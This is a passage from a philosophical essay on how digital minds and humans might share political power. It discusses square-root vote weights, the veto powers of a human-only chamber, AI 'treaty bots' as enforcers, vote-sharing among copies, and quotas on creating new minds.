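The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so under the square-root rule digital minds have 31.6 votes for every one that humans have. The human share is therefore 1 ÷ 32.6, or 3.1%.

The malapportionment index stays below 0.5, as it does for any two units with equal representation. It is 0.499 at a thousand digital minds per human and 0.499999 at a million, while a human's vote counts 1,000 times as much as a digital mind's in the first case and a million times as much in the second. Anyone who wanted to cap the inequality between the two groups would have to use the ratio of vote weights.

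Humans would have asked for a chamber because they expected the digital population to grow, so digital minds could not easily argue that unforeseen growth had voided the agreement. But they could argue that it had become too burdensome. With a thousand digital minds per human, a bare majority of humans, about one in 2,000 of the combined population, could block a law that everyone else wanted. In Switzerland, the smallest minority that could in theory block an amendment is roughly 9% of voters. The speed of change would also be new. If the digital population doubled every year, its ratio to the human population would grow as much in a little over two years as the ratio between the largest and smallest American states has grown since 1790.

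The human population could also shrink. If the agreement guaranteed humans half of all power whatever their number, a few thousand survivors would still hold that half, so the terms should probably include a minimum population.

The 50% share also depends on counting digital minds as one unit. If they split into nine units with equal seats, humans would have only a tenth of the seats. Square-root weights have the same weakness. Dividing the eight trillion digital minds into 100 equal groups would multiply their combined weight by ten and cut the human share from 3.1% to 0.3%. Protecting humans would require fixing the human share. Otherwise, digital minds could dilute it by forming new units, as Congress diluted the older states' share of the Senate by admitting new ones.

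A share of the votes gives a group a veto only if laws need a large enough majority. In a single house, humans with 3.1% of the votes could block a law alone only if it needed more than 96.9% to pass. They would not need half the votes for a veto, since just over a third would let them block any law that needed two-thirds.

Schwitzgebel considers giving AI systems votes weighted by the probability that they are persons. If that probability were 15%, each would have 0.15 of a vote. With a thousand AI systems per human, humans would have only 0.7% of the total vote, so Schwitzgebel is right that fractional votes could overwhelm human ones. And if the systems really were persons, having only a fraction of a vote would make them second-class citizens.

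### When digital minds no longer need humans

American states stayed in the union partly because they needed one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that artificial persons would need humans in the same way. They start from what Rawls called the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. People share a territory, have roughly similar powers, are vulnerable to one another, and live with moderate scarcity. But artificial persons could divide into many copies, last indefinitely, and live on computation and energy instead of food and shelter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city. Artificial persons might be able to keep a fair agreement but have no self-interested reason to enter one.

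If digital minds did nearly all the work and also staffed the courts and the police, humans would depend on the digital minds' sense of justice, or on enforcement that the majority could not disable. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Because digital minds can be exact copies, a state could have any number of enforcers committed to a constitution or minority rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them.

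Bostrom and Shulman suggest two ways for parties that distrust each other to trust the same enforcer. They could build it together so that both understood it, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. Or the less sophisticated side could design it and the other could inspect it, which fails if the designers cannot make it capable enough.

Humans would probably become the less sophisticated side and face both problems, so they would do better to build the enforcer early, while they could still check the work. But an early enforcer would later have to restrain much more capable minds. If digital engineers upgraded it, humans would have to trust the upgrade.

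Bostrom and Shulman also think many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence. Such bots might be digital minds themselves, with a claim to vote and to reconsider the terms they were built to enforce. Treaty bots would also enforce bad agreements. Bostrom and Shulman list tyrannical rule among the things the technology could preserve, and American slaveholders would have valued an enforcer that no election could influence.

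### One budget under three kinds of veto

How much a human chamber would protect humans, and how much it would disadvantage digital minds, depends on its powers. Suppose humans are one in a thousand voters. All persons elect the first house, with one vote each, and only humans elect the second. In October the first house passes a budget for the year starting in January that doubles spending on public computing and cuts human pensions by a fifth. The human chamber rejects it.

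If the chamber has a full veto, the result depends on what happens if no new budget has passed by January. If all spending stops, human pensioners lose their whole income while trying to save a fifth of it. Digital minds can live on less, although at a thousand times human speed they would experience a month without a budget as 83 years. If last year's budget continues instead, pensions are safe but digital minds lose. If their number doubled during the year, the same computing budget would give each of them half as much. Humans could then demand large concessions in return for their consent, and the two sides would be in the kind of two-unit deadlock that helped to end Czechoslovakia.

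With a delaying power like the House of Lords' power over money bills, the human chamber could hold up the budget for a month, but the pension cut would still take effect in January. Delay can give a chamber time to win over the public, as Lord Midleton hoped, but humans would be a tiny part of this public. A longer delay, until after an election a year later, might leave humans worse off, because the digital population would have doubled again, reducing the human share of voters to 0.05%. Delay would help only if digital minds were closely divided or if enough of them cared what happened to humans.

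A third design would limit the veto to listed subjects, such as human pensions, taxes on homes and savings, humans' civil rights, and the chamber's own powers. The government could then start spending the computing money in January, while pensions stayed as they were and the first house made up the difference elsewhere. The constitution would have to require separate bills for the listed subjects, as Australia's does for taxes and ordinary spending, so that the first house could not attach a pension cut to the rest of the budget.

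| Power of the human chamber | Pensions in January | Public computing in January |
|---|---|---|
| Full veto, spending stops | None | None |
| Full veto, last year's budget continues | Unchanged | Unchanged in total, half as much per digital mind |
| One month's delay | Cut by a fifth | Doubled in total |
| Veto over listed subjects | Unchanged | Doubled in total |

The limited veto works best in this example, because it protects the pensions and lets the majority govern. Someone would still have to decide which measures were on the list. Britain gives a similar task to the Speaker of the Commons, but a Speaker chosen by the digital majority would have a conflict of interest. A panel with equal numbers from each side would be fairer, though it would need a rule for ties.

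The first house could also harm humans without legislating on a listed subject. If the extra computing doubled the price of electricity, an unchanged pension would buy less. Linking pensions to prices would solve that problem, but nobody could list every problem of this kind in advance.

The list could also protect too much. A veto over laws about "human property" would cover human-owned hardware that digital minds run on, so the owners could block any law against switching those minds off. A fair list would have to exclude any hardware running a digital mind.

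### Sharing votes or limiting numbers

Other rules might stop digital minds from outvoting humans, such as making copies share a vote. Schwitzgebel shows how hard this rule would be to apply to a mind that can divide and merge. Such a mind might split into a thousand copies, recombine the next day, then split again and leave 200 copies to live separately. If the copies shared a vote, the mind couldn't decide an election by splitting beforehand. But the 200 would have almost no representation unless they merged back, which for them might be like dying.

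A copy's share could instead grow to a full vote over time, but the law would have to specify whether to measure that time by the calendar or by the copy's experience. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience eighteen years in less than a week. If the law required eighteen calendar years, the same copy would experience a wait of 18,000 years.

The effect of vote-sharing would also depend on the digital minds' ancestry. If all eight trillion were copies of eight million originals, they would have eight million votes between them, and humans would have 99.9% of the total. If engineers had built each one separately, vote-sharing would change nothing and humans would have 0.1%, even though the digital minds could have the same needs and abilities in either case.

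Limits on creating minds would apply earlier. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect governments would restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing a fixed quota of permits. A bond would prevent creators from leaving new minds in poverty, but a rich faction could still pay for a majority. A quota would limit numbers directly. If the human population stayed the same, eight million digital minds that doubled every year would outnumber humans after ten years. A quota that allowed 1% growth a year would postpone that for almost seven centuries.

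Schwitzgebel defends a stricter limit, the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, under which developers would build only AI systems that clearly have the moral status of persons or clearly do not. He admits that this might prevent very valuable advances and would need an unlikely degree of coordination among companies and governments.

A quota has a moral advantage over vote-sharing and a human chamber because it does not give any existing person a lesser vote. Enforcing it would be intrusive, since anyone with enough hardware could break it in private. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors that examine a private computer, report any crime, and forget everything else. The quota would also have to apply almost everywhere, because a country without one could gain a large economic advantage from its extra workers. If the quota failed, the additional minds would already exist and have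 the same claim to a vote as any others. A human chamber could still protect humans then, but only if they had already established it.
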